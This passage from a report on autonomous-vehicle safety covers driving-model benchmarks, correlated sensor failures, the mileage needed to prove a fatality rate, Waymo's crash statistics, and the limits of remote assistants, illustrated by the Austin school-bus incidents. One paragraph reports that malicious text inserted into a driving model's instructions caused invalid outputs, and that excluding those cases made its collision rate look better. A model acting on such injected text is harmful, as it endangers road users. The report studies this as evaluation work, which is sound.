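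DriveAnswer comes closest to driving with a separate group of questions about whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop. The correct answer is "slow" in 77% of the 161 test questions. Even after fine-tuning, Qwen chose the right action in 76% of cases and Gemma in at most 68%, so neither beat a program that always answers "slow". Before tuning, four of the five models never abstained on the weak sets for these questions. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as a driving test, because the strong sets include images from after the moment of the decision, which a car on the road would not have.

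Predicted paths are closer to the task, but the test by Liao and colleagues uses recordings. If the system brakes late, the next image still comes from where the human driver was, so the test doesn't show whether the error would have grown or the system would have corrected it. A lucky guess can also get a good path score. A model that assumes a pedestrian will stay at the kerb gets full credit whenever she does, even if it didn't have enough evidence to tell.

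Question tests are useful because they show when a model is guessing without enough visual evidence. They matter most for systems that pass a model's conclusions to a planner, such as a hint that a blind spot is empty. The results strengthen the case against letting these systems drop a precaution because the model reported that an area was clear, but they can't be used to estimate how many crashes such a model would cause or prevent.

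Abstention also has to lead to a safe action, because a car in traffic still has to be controlled when the model gives no answer. The car could treat the area in question as unknown and slow down, or ask a remote assistant, who can also be wrong. Developers also have to count abstentions when they evaluate a model. When Liao and colleagues inserted malicious text into the instructions of RoboDriveVLM, it produced no valid path in 2,916 of 5,689 cases. Its measured collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10% because the calculation left out the invalid cases. Liao and colleagues therefore proposed a score that penalises missing paths.

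A more direct test would put the paired images of DriveAnswer into a driving simulation that responds to the car's actions. In one run the car would receive enough images to tell that a pedestrian is walking towards the road, and in the other it would receive too few. A system that recognises insufficient evidence should slow down in the second run as well, before it can tell what she is doing.

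## How reliability is tested before and measured after deployment

A detector that misses pedestrians in 10% of images sounds unfit for the road, but a car rarely depends on a single image. At ten images a second, it has ten chances to detect someone in the first second. If the misses are independent, meaning that one miss makes the next no more likely, the chance of ten in a row is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

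If a detector misses one in ten images of pedestrians and its misses are fully correlated, so that it misses either every image of a given pedestrian or none, the chance that it misses a pedestrian entirely is one in ten. A test that scores single images gives this detector the same result as one whose misses are independent, although the second is less likely to miss every image of a pedestrian.

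Real detectors fall between these extremes, because successive images show the pedestrian in the same clothes, against the same background and in the same light. Suppose something makes the pedestrian unrecognisable throughout 1% of encounters, and in the other encounters the detector has an independent 9.1% chance of missing the pedestrian in each image. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but it misses the pedestrian in every image in about one encounter in a hundred.

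A system can also fail without missing a pedestrian ten times in a row. If the tracker needs three detections to confirm a pedestrian and the car needs that confirmation within half a second, three misses in the first five images make the confirmation too late. Even if misses are independent, this happens in about one in 117 encounters. A useful test therefore measures how often the system detects a person in time rather than how many images it gets right.

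### Redundancy and shared causes

The same reasoning applies to several sensors on one car. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss a pedestrian in 1% of encounters. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a parked van. The chance that both miss her is then

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

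or about one in 925. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness improves this only to about one in 1,000, although three independent sensors would all miss her once in a million encounters.

Misses by a camera and a radar are much more independent in glare, which blinds only the camera, than when a van blocks both sensors. A developer therefore needs to know what causes the misses before multiplying the sensors' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss. Two neural networks trained on the same data may also fail together, for example on a posture that the data lacked.

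### What failure-free miles can prove

Driving on real roads avoids the need to model these correlations, but serious failures are so rare that it takes enormous distances to measure them. If a failure occurs at a constant average rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

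According to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), an estimated 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025. A company's cars would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, and twice that distance to show that it is no more than half as high.

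Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the first of these distances. But *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, neither directly Waymo's responsibility. With two fatal crashes, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, and the distance needed for it to match the national rate rises to about 570 million miles.

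Raifman, a transport safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that those two crashes gave Waymo a higher death rate per mile than American drivers, who have about one death every 80 million miles. The arithmetic is right, but two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The national figure also counts deaths on all roads, including motorways, while the Waymo figure counts each of its cars involved in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding motorways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, higher than Waymo's 1.6.

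The fatality record doesn't support either side yet. Raifman agrees that Waymo hasn't driven far enough for clear conclusions, and Waymo says the same about fatal crashes. Koopman estimates that it would need to drive around 2 billion miles.

Even hundreds of millions of miles of driving provide limited evidence of how reliably a car handles hidden pedestrians, because it encounters so few of them. If someone steps out from a hidden place in front of a Waymo, close enough to need an emergency response, once every 100,000 miles, then 271.3 million miles contain about 2,700 such encounters. Even if the cars had handled every one, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about one in 900. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a failure, or 3 billion miles.

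The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University suspects that a faulty update made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses. If a new version has driven only 20 million miles, the number of encounters in the example falls to 200 and the upper bound becomes 1.5%. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly group software versions, and that splitting the mileage weakens the statistics. Both points are true, but pooled data give the average for several versions rather than the rate for the one now on the road.

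### Staged obstructions

Developers can use a test track to stage encounters that happen too rarely on public roads. For example, a dummy crosses from behind a parked car while the test car approaches at a set speed. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has tested automatic emergency braking with pedestrian dummies for years, but in simplified scenes. From 2026 it adds "robustness layers", which make a standard scene more realistic, for instance by adding street clutter that doesn't fully hide the pedestrian.

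Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, studied real crashes to decide which test changes matter. Their project, run by a Swedish test track with carmakers and insurers, supplied proposals for the new tests. They found that the view was obstructed in 41% of German crashes in which a car and a pedestrian crossed paths on straight courses, so a test with a clear view doesn't represent a large share of these crashes.

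In 2026, each robustness test changes only one parameter of the standard scene. In the same German data, 28% of the crashes happened at night, dusk or dawn. If darkness and obstruction are unrelated, about 11% of the crashes involved both, a combination these tests never cover. Changing one parameter at a time keeps the number of tests practical. With five factors of four settings each, it takes 16 tests, while covering every combination takes 1,024. Petersson and colleagues expect that Euro NCAP could include more realistic scenarios in 2029.

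Track tests also don't test behaviour that their designers fix in advance. The dummy follows a planned path and the car's approach speed is preset, so a good result doesn't show that the car would have slowed down before a school. Manufacturers know the scenes beforehand and can tune their systems to them. A test that rewards braking also needs to be paired with one where the obstruction is harmless, because a car that brakes at every van would easily pass the braking test alone.

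### Simulating the errors of perception

Simulation can cover many more combinations. The most literal kind generates artificial camera images and lidar points and runs the real detector on them, which takes a lot of computing. A perception error model skips that step. It takes the true list of road users, W, and returns the list that the car's software would have produced:

Ŵ = W + E

Engineers give the planner a version of the simulated scene that contains perception errors, such as a missing pedestrian, a shifted bounding box or a wrong object class. The simulated car drives according to that version, and the engineers record whether it hits anyone in the original scene.

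A good model makes the errors depend on an object's position, its size, how much of it is hidden and what happened a moment earlier. The last factor matters most for the correlations discussed above. If a detector misses 10% of images overall, but a miss follows a miss 80% of the time, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about one in 75. A simulation that draws each error independently would give a chance of one in ten billion, so it would almost never show the resulting collision.

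Engineers can also make rare errors more frequent in simulation. If a long series of misses occurs once in 100,000 encounters, they can insert it into one in ten simulated encounters and count each resulting collision as 1/10,000 of a collision. This method, called importance sampling, estimates the true collision rate from far fewer simulations. Researchers have also found that they can systematically construct errors that barely affect a detector's usual score but cause the planner to collide with something.

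A perception error model reproduces only the errors in the data used to build it. If that data contains no pedestrian trapped under a car, the model has no basis for simulating how the detector would fail on one. Its estimate of the collision rate also depends on how often hidden people appear in the simulated streets, and that frequency has to come from real traffic.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

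Ordinary detection scores treat all objects alike, so a developer can instead weight each one by how much it matters to the car. If dᵢ is 1 when the system detects object i and 0 when it misses it, and wᵢ is the object's weight, the weighted detection rate is

R = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a test contains 1,000 objects, and only 20 of them could enter the car's path before it could stop. One detector misses ten objects, all parked far away. Another misses two, both among the 20. The second has the higher ordinary detection rate, 99.8% against 99.0%. But if the 20 objects each have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, the first detector scores 100% and the second 90%.

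The result is only as good as the weights. A rule based on present distance and speed may give no weight to a child standing still on the pavement who is about to run. A measure based on the planner's response, such as the one Honda's researchers used for hidden road users, gives too little weight to hazards the planner wrongly ignores. Both leave out a hidden person whom nobody labelled, because she isn't on the list of objects.

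### Harm without a malfunction

Someone has to decide which situations these tests cover and what counts as passing. For road vehicles, two international standards address different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera or a software bug. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned. Such harm comes from a design limitation combined with a triggering condition, such as a low sun, or from misuse that the designers could have foreseen. Uber's test car in Tempe fits ISO 21448 well, because its software worked as designed but the design assigned no goal of crossing to pedestrians outside crosswalks.

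*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer needs both analyses. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. The lowest combined rating, QM (quality management), imposes no special safety requirements. Some engineers conclude that a component with this rating can't endanger anyone.

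Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give a counterexample. A neural network judges whether a road is suitable for a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The network wrongly accepts a road, so the feature switches on where it shouldn't. The ISO 26262 analysis rates this QM because the driver remains responsible. But the same event could cause severe injuries and isn't trivial to control, so ISO 21448 requires the developer to assess the remaining risk. They assume that this risk is too high rather than calculating it, and propose using several different sensing methods to confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

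The developer has to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, for instance that the system be at least as safe overall as what it replaces. Validation targets for each type of scenario follow from this criterion. Suppose it allows one collision with a hidden pedestrian per 10 million miles, and such pedestrians appear once every 100,000 miles. The car may then fail in one of every 100 encounters. By the 3/n rule, 300 staged encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. But if hidden pedestrians actually appear ten times as often, the car may fail in only one of every 1,000 encounters, and showing this would take 3,000 encounters without a failure.

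ISO 21448 gives developers a method for arguing that a system is safe, but the argument depends on their figures. The analysis can also omit a triggering condition that nobody thought of, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle, which few analysts would have listed before December 2023.

### Waymo's crash rates

Once a fleet is large enough, its crash record provides a check on the testing done before deployment. Waymo publishes the most detailed record, using a method that appeared in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The company counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It uses police records from the same counties to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. This benchmark leaves out motorways and gives more weight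 to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

The results to June 2026 cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Crashes, regardless of fault | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
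| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Injury crashes with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crashes with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. If the benchmark of 93 is right, seven crashes represent a reduction of 84% to 97%, with 95% confidence. The benchmark is harder to verify. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human rate to account for this. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

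Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently compared Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. They read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of raising the human figures. That left 64 Waymo crashes, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study is a preprint, and deciding which crashes to keep was subjective, but at least two of its three authors had to agree on each case.

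Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.33. For Los Angeles, the benchmarks are 2.49 and 1.73. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of these differences. For San Francisco, however, the benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.27, and the adjustment would raise IIHS's only to 1.87. The remaining gap is probably due to geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets that its cars use. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the percentage reduction. By IIHS's own figures, the reduction in San Francisco is still about 76%.

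Critics also object that many of Waymo's cars are empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Empty cars don't distort comparisons of pedestrian injuries or airbag deployments, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by humans, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. It has no crash rate for NIEON, its imaginary attentive driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively.

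This evidence doesn't cover other robotaxi companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that they don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president accepts that the cars studied are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but warns that current data collection isn't enough to monitor a large expansion.

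### What a total implies about one kind of failure

Waymo argues that pedestrians regularly appear from behind parked cars, so its overall crash rates wouldn't be so low if its cars couldn't handle them. This is partly right, because a common and serious weakness would show up in the total, but a rare one might not. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes, including five of an unusual type. If robotaxis had four times as many of that type but 82% fewer of the rest, they would have 199 crashes in all, which is still 80% fewer than human drivers.

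The pedestrian count is more informative. In the German data, 52% of crashes between cars and pedestrians were on straight crossing paths, and 41% of those involved an obstruction. If the same shares held in Waymo's cities, about 20 of the 93 expected crashes would involve a hidden pedestrian. Even if all seven of Waymo's crashes involved a hidden pedestrian, that would be about a third of the human figure. The German shares may not transfer well, but this is fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer hidden pedestrians than average drivers do.

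The evidence is much weaker for narrower groups. If two of the 93 expected crashes involved children near a school at drop-off time, a single collision like the one in Santa Monica would be consistent with cars that are either much safer or less safe than human drivers in that situation. The IIHS study found one reportable Waymo crash with a pedestrian, so the 95% interval for Waymo's pedestrian crash rate runs from 3% to 169% of the human rate. For cyclists, with three crashes, the estimate is 119% of the human rate, and the interval runs from 38% to 369%.

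Investigators also have difficulty sorting crashes by cause, because the companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the forms' structured fields. The model classified 7.5% of crashes with a recorded injury as too minor to report because the descriptions didn't mention the injury. It did the same for 17.9% of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, because the descriptions left out the airbag. Descriptions could also leave out details needed to identify the cause, such as a van that blocked the view.

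### What the cars drove into

NHTSA has sorted the crash reports of all companies by type. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a presentation from February, covers 1,437 crashes of light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In 127 of them, automated driving was engaged and the car hit something ahead of it other than a vehicle in traffic:

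| What the car hit | No safety driver | Safety driver on board | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object or other | 88 | 14 | 102 |
| Pedestrian or animal | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Parked vehicle | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Four in five of these frontal crashes were therefore with objects such as fallen debris, speed bumps, gate arms and hanging chains. Many of these are thin or low, and a detector can miss them even when they are in full view, as the delivery drones apparently did with cables. Better planning for hidden pedestrians would not prevent such crashes.

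The table doesn't show that people are a minor part of the problem, because it counts crashes regardless of severity, and for most of the period companies had to report even a scrape. The figures also include no mileage, and Espeland states that they support no safety claims. A more detailed chart in the same presentation separates pedestrians from animals and puts pedestrians at about 5% of these crashes, or about six. Neither the table nor the chart shows whether anything had blocked the car's view, so anywhere from none to about six of the crashes could have involved a hidden pedestrian.

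## What human supervisors and remote operators can and cannot correct

Testing can't remove every perception error before a vehicle enters service, so companies also rely on people to catch some of those that remain. A person can do that only if she notices the error, or the software alerts her to a problem, while there is still time to act. People do this work in four roles:

- A driver who supervises driver assistance sits at the wheel, watches the road and can brake or steer at any moment.
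- A safety operator watches over a vehicle under test, either from inside it or from nearby, and does so as a job.
- A remote assistant answers questions from an automated vehicle that keeps control of its own motion.
- A remote pilot (for a drone) or shore controller (for a ship) can send commands that change the craft's course, sometimes while watching several craft at once.

In practice, remote assistance can include remote control. Waymo's ordinary assistants only give advice, but its Event Response Team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

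### The time a person needs

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of them in driving simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone or other device. This is the time to the driver's first action, which may not be the right one.

The examples from earlier sections allow very different amounts of time:

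| Situation | Time available | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs out in front of a car travelling at 17 mph | About 0.8 seconds | Brake, if she is driving or already has her foot at the brake |
| A helicopter and a drone approach each other head-on | Under 8 seconds | Order the drone to descend, if she decides within about 3 seconds |
| Two ships 4 kilometres apart approach head-on at 12 knots each | More than 5 minutes | Study the encounter, call the other ship and order a turn |
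| A car has stopped for a school bus | As long as the car stays put | Look at the bus for as long as she needs |

The 0.8 seconds comes from the figures assumed earlier for Santa Monica, where the girl came into view 5.9 metres before the point of impact. At the assumed speed, a car covers 20 metres during an average takeover. A remote driver would do no better, because the picture and the command would each be delayed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, which would leave about half a second to notice the girl, decide and brake. In the actual collision, the remote assistant's work began after the impact. The NTSB reports that the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

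A handover works much better if the software can announce it in advance, such as when the car is about to leave its operational design domain. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems for motorways, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. The software can't give that much notice if the reason for the handover is a person behind a van whom it hasn't detected.

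A driver who is watching the road can react sooner than one who isn't, but she may still brake later than she would in ordinary driving because she waits to see whether the system will brake. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle. The system would normally start braking 32 metres away, at a comfortable 3 m/s², but this time it doesn't. If the driver, watching the road throughout, needs half a second past that point to be sure and another second to press the pedal, the car travels 21 of the 32 metres before it starts to slow. Even braking at 7 m/s², it hits the vehicle at about 21 km/h.

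### Attention over hours and months

People are also poor at watching for rare events. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and had to report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the second.

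Driving is more varied than watching a blank dial, but the errors a driver has to catch can be much rarer than the signals on a dial. If driver assistance makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, someone who drives for an hour a day at 30 mph will meet one about once a year. She gets little practice at correcting mistakes, and the uneventful days in between lead her to believe that her attention isn't needed.

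Better software can improve safety by less than it reduces mistakes, because drivers who trust it may correct fewer of them. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver corrects 90% of them, so one goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. A new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the driver has come to trust it and corrects only half. One mistake now goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles, so a tenfold drop in mistakes has only halved the number that go uncorrected.

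Driver monitoring, usually by a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, is the most direct remedy for distraction, but its value depends on when it reacts. A monitor that warns after five seconds of looking away would have warned Uber's operator in Tempe at about the moment she looked up, one second before impact. A monitor that added up the time she spent looking away over the whole trip could have intervened much earlier.

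Eye tracking also can't show whether a driver expects to have to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people use highly reliable but imperfect driving assistance on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. When the system failed to respond to a stationary car or a bag in the lane, 21 of them drove into the object while looking at it. A test track feels safer than a street, so the share may be lower in traffic, but the experiment is strong evidence that having eyes on the road doesn't prove a driver is supervising the system.

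### The rowing scull in Baltimore

During a test on 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous boat hit a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water just before impact, and the scull was a total loss.

The test required the boat's operators to switch off its collision avoidance. A crew observed the test from another vessel just north of the site. The US Coast Guard faulted the observers for not staying attentive, according to findings reproduced in Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*. The crew was also smaller than planned, and the testers did not keep to the location and procedures they had proposed.

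None of this is evidence about perception, because with collision avoidance off, the boat would not have dodged the scull even if its sensors had tracked it perfectly. The testers had turned off one of two safeguards and then weakened the other.

The Coast Guard recommends better training and suggests that owners consider a minimum number of observers. It also wants companies to tell the local captain of the port, a Coast Guard officer, whenever they deviate from the plan, particularly if they deactivate a safety feature. These measures are useful partly because someone can check the size and position of a crew before the boat moves, but not whether the crew will pay attention. A switch that stops the boat unless an observer keeps holding it would add some protection against an absent or incapacitated observer, though an observer could hold it without looking at the water.

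### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

A stopped school bus seems well suited to human help, because the car can wait while a person looks. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the driver's side) extended, because children may be about to cross the road.

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The car passed close to children getting off on one side, then went past the stop arm on the other. Given Waymo's mileage, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

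In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the buses. Some cars didn't stop at all, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Others stopped for a few seconds and then drove around the bus, or passed one stop arm, halted beside the bus and then passed the second. Children appear in six of the videos. The Straits Times reports that in one incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

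Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the path. The detector may have worked perfectly in these cases, but the software wrongly inferred that the bus was trying to move.

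The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first event. It attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

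By then there was reason to doubt the fix. The Austin school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The last was for an incident that same day. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for almost a minute before the Waymo passed it, the district's police chief told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). Waymo's 12 citations also leave eight of the 20 unexplained. Those eight may have had other causes, or Waymo may not have linked them to the fault.

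### The question on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. It was a clear, dry morning. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account:

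1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it, travelling in the same direction as the bus.
3. The Waymo, still stationary, sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
5. The assistant replied "No".
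6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. A remote human made the mistake in the Waymo's case, and the human drivers of the five other vehicles that passed the bus ignored or overlooked the same signals.

The Waymo stopped, stayed where it was and requested help, which is what engineers want software to do when it is uncertain. It relied on a person for a fact about the bus, and that person gave the wrong answer, so this was not simply a repeat of the recalled fault.

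### What the assistant could see

Waymo's assistants can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, view a 3D model of what the software has detected, and rewind the recording, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The NTSB has not said which of these the assistant used, how large the bus appeared or how long the exchange took.

The car's position should have given a fair view of the bus's signals. Stop arms face forwards as well as back, so they are almost head-on to an oncoming vehicle. The three cars that passed between the Waymo and the bus may have hidden the arms briefly, but the flashing lights are near the roof of the bus, above most cars. If the assistant looked at a still image instead of video, the lights could have been between flashes. The software's model of the scene may also have misled the assistant if it showed the bus without its signals.

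Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. That is unlikely to have been the main problem, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, and only a picture from before the stop would have shown them folded in. The office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence. According to its report, Waymo's overseas staff, about half of the total, need only a local licence, but this assistant was in Michigan.

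The wording of the question may have mattered more. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. An assistant could also take "signals" to mean turn signals. Asking "Are red lights flashing or is a stop arm out?", with "can't tell" as a third answer, would remove both ambiguities. The NTSB's account doesn't show whether the assistant could answer "can't tell".

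It is also unclear whether the assistant took enough time. The Verge reports that Waymo told the senator these exchanges "typically last only seconds". Unlike a driver, a remote assistant joins the scene partway through and doesn't know what just happened. Rewinding the video would show the bus pulling up and extending its arms. That takes time, but nothing on East Oltorf Street required a quick reply. The other traffic may have added pressure or false reassurance, since an assistant who sees several cars pass a bus may assume its signals are off. CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask the assistant, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

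### Why the car followed bad advice

All seven companies that answered the senator claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office is right that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, but the claim is more plausible for some kinds of advice than for others.

If an assistant proposes a path that runs through a pedestrian, the car can reject it because its own sensors detect her. If the car asks whether a bus has active signals, it does so because its own perception hasn't settled the matter. Suppose the software starts with an 80% probability that the signals are active and treats assistants as right 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to

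0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 3.9%

The answer almost completely overrides the car's initial assessment, which was correct. Had the software started at 99%, the same "No" would have lowered its estimate to 50%, and the car should still have stayed where it was. But software with such a high initial estimate would probably not have requested advice. The software's own estimate is therefore weakest as a check on advice when cars request it.

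In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman also argues that a remote assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task, whatever the company calls it. Waymo replies that its assistants never steer or brake and that the car can reject their suggestions. In Austin the car controlled its own steering and speed, but the assistant's answer appears to have determined whether it moved. For safety purposes, companies should treat such an answer as a driving decision.

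### After the recall

Two days later, another Waymo passed an Austin bus serving pupils with special needs. According to Education Week (2026), the district had documented 23 incidents by late January, when the NTSB opened its investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency later added an incident of 25 March to its investigation.

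On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall has worked. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March.

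Both statements can be true. Austin's count rose by only three between 1 December and late January, or about 1.5 a month. At that rate, there would be about six more in four months of school, and the chance of none would be roughly one in 400. If the district is still recording and reporting violations as before, the lack of citations is good evidence that Waymo's cars have improved there.

It is weaker evidence for other cities. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports in Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car. Most of the Austin incidents up to January seem to have happened before the fix was complete. If most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened afterwards, the agency must have found a substantial number later, elsewhere or in Waymo's own records. A count of citations would miss many of those incidents.

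Waymo said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers do set a low standard, since the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations between August and NewsNation's report. But a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group met, which neither side has published. Waymo says in its recall report that its safety board considered how often humans pass school buses, but it doesn't give the figures.

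Waymo's managers had the most time to prevent these incidents. On 20 November the district asked the company to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses, and the company refused. Waymo took weeks to find and fix the original fault, but it could have suspended service at those times within a day. Koopman lists other measures that Waymo apparently didn't take, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses. He also asks what evidence should make a company suspend service, and who outside the company should have a say.

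### When software should ask for help

Engineers can program a car to ask for help whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and a car did ask for help on East Oltorf Street. This method doesn't catch errors that the software makes confidently, which may be common, judging by the vision-language models that answer without enough evidence. The recall report mentions no requests for help from the cars that drove on to get out of a bus's way.

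If cars ask for help more readily, humans can catch more errors, but the company needs more staff. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars ask. Waymo's staffing gives a loose upper limit on its rate. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Those cars drove over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each exchange takes 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause can handle 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate must be lower, because nobody works without a pause and some of the 70 deal with crashes and emergencies.

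A second opinion would add time to only some of these exchanges. As with two sensors, though, it helps much less if both assistants tend to make the same mistakes. If each gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and half of these errors have a shared cause, such as a blocked view or an ambiguous question, both will be wrong about once in 200 cases. It would therefore be better to show the second assistant a different camera view or an earlier part of the video, and to word the question differently. A company could ask for a second opinion only when the answer would let the car pass a possible school bus, since a mistaken "Yes" just makes the car wait.

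### Staffing rules

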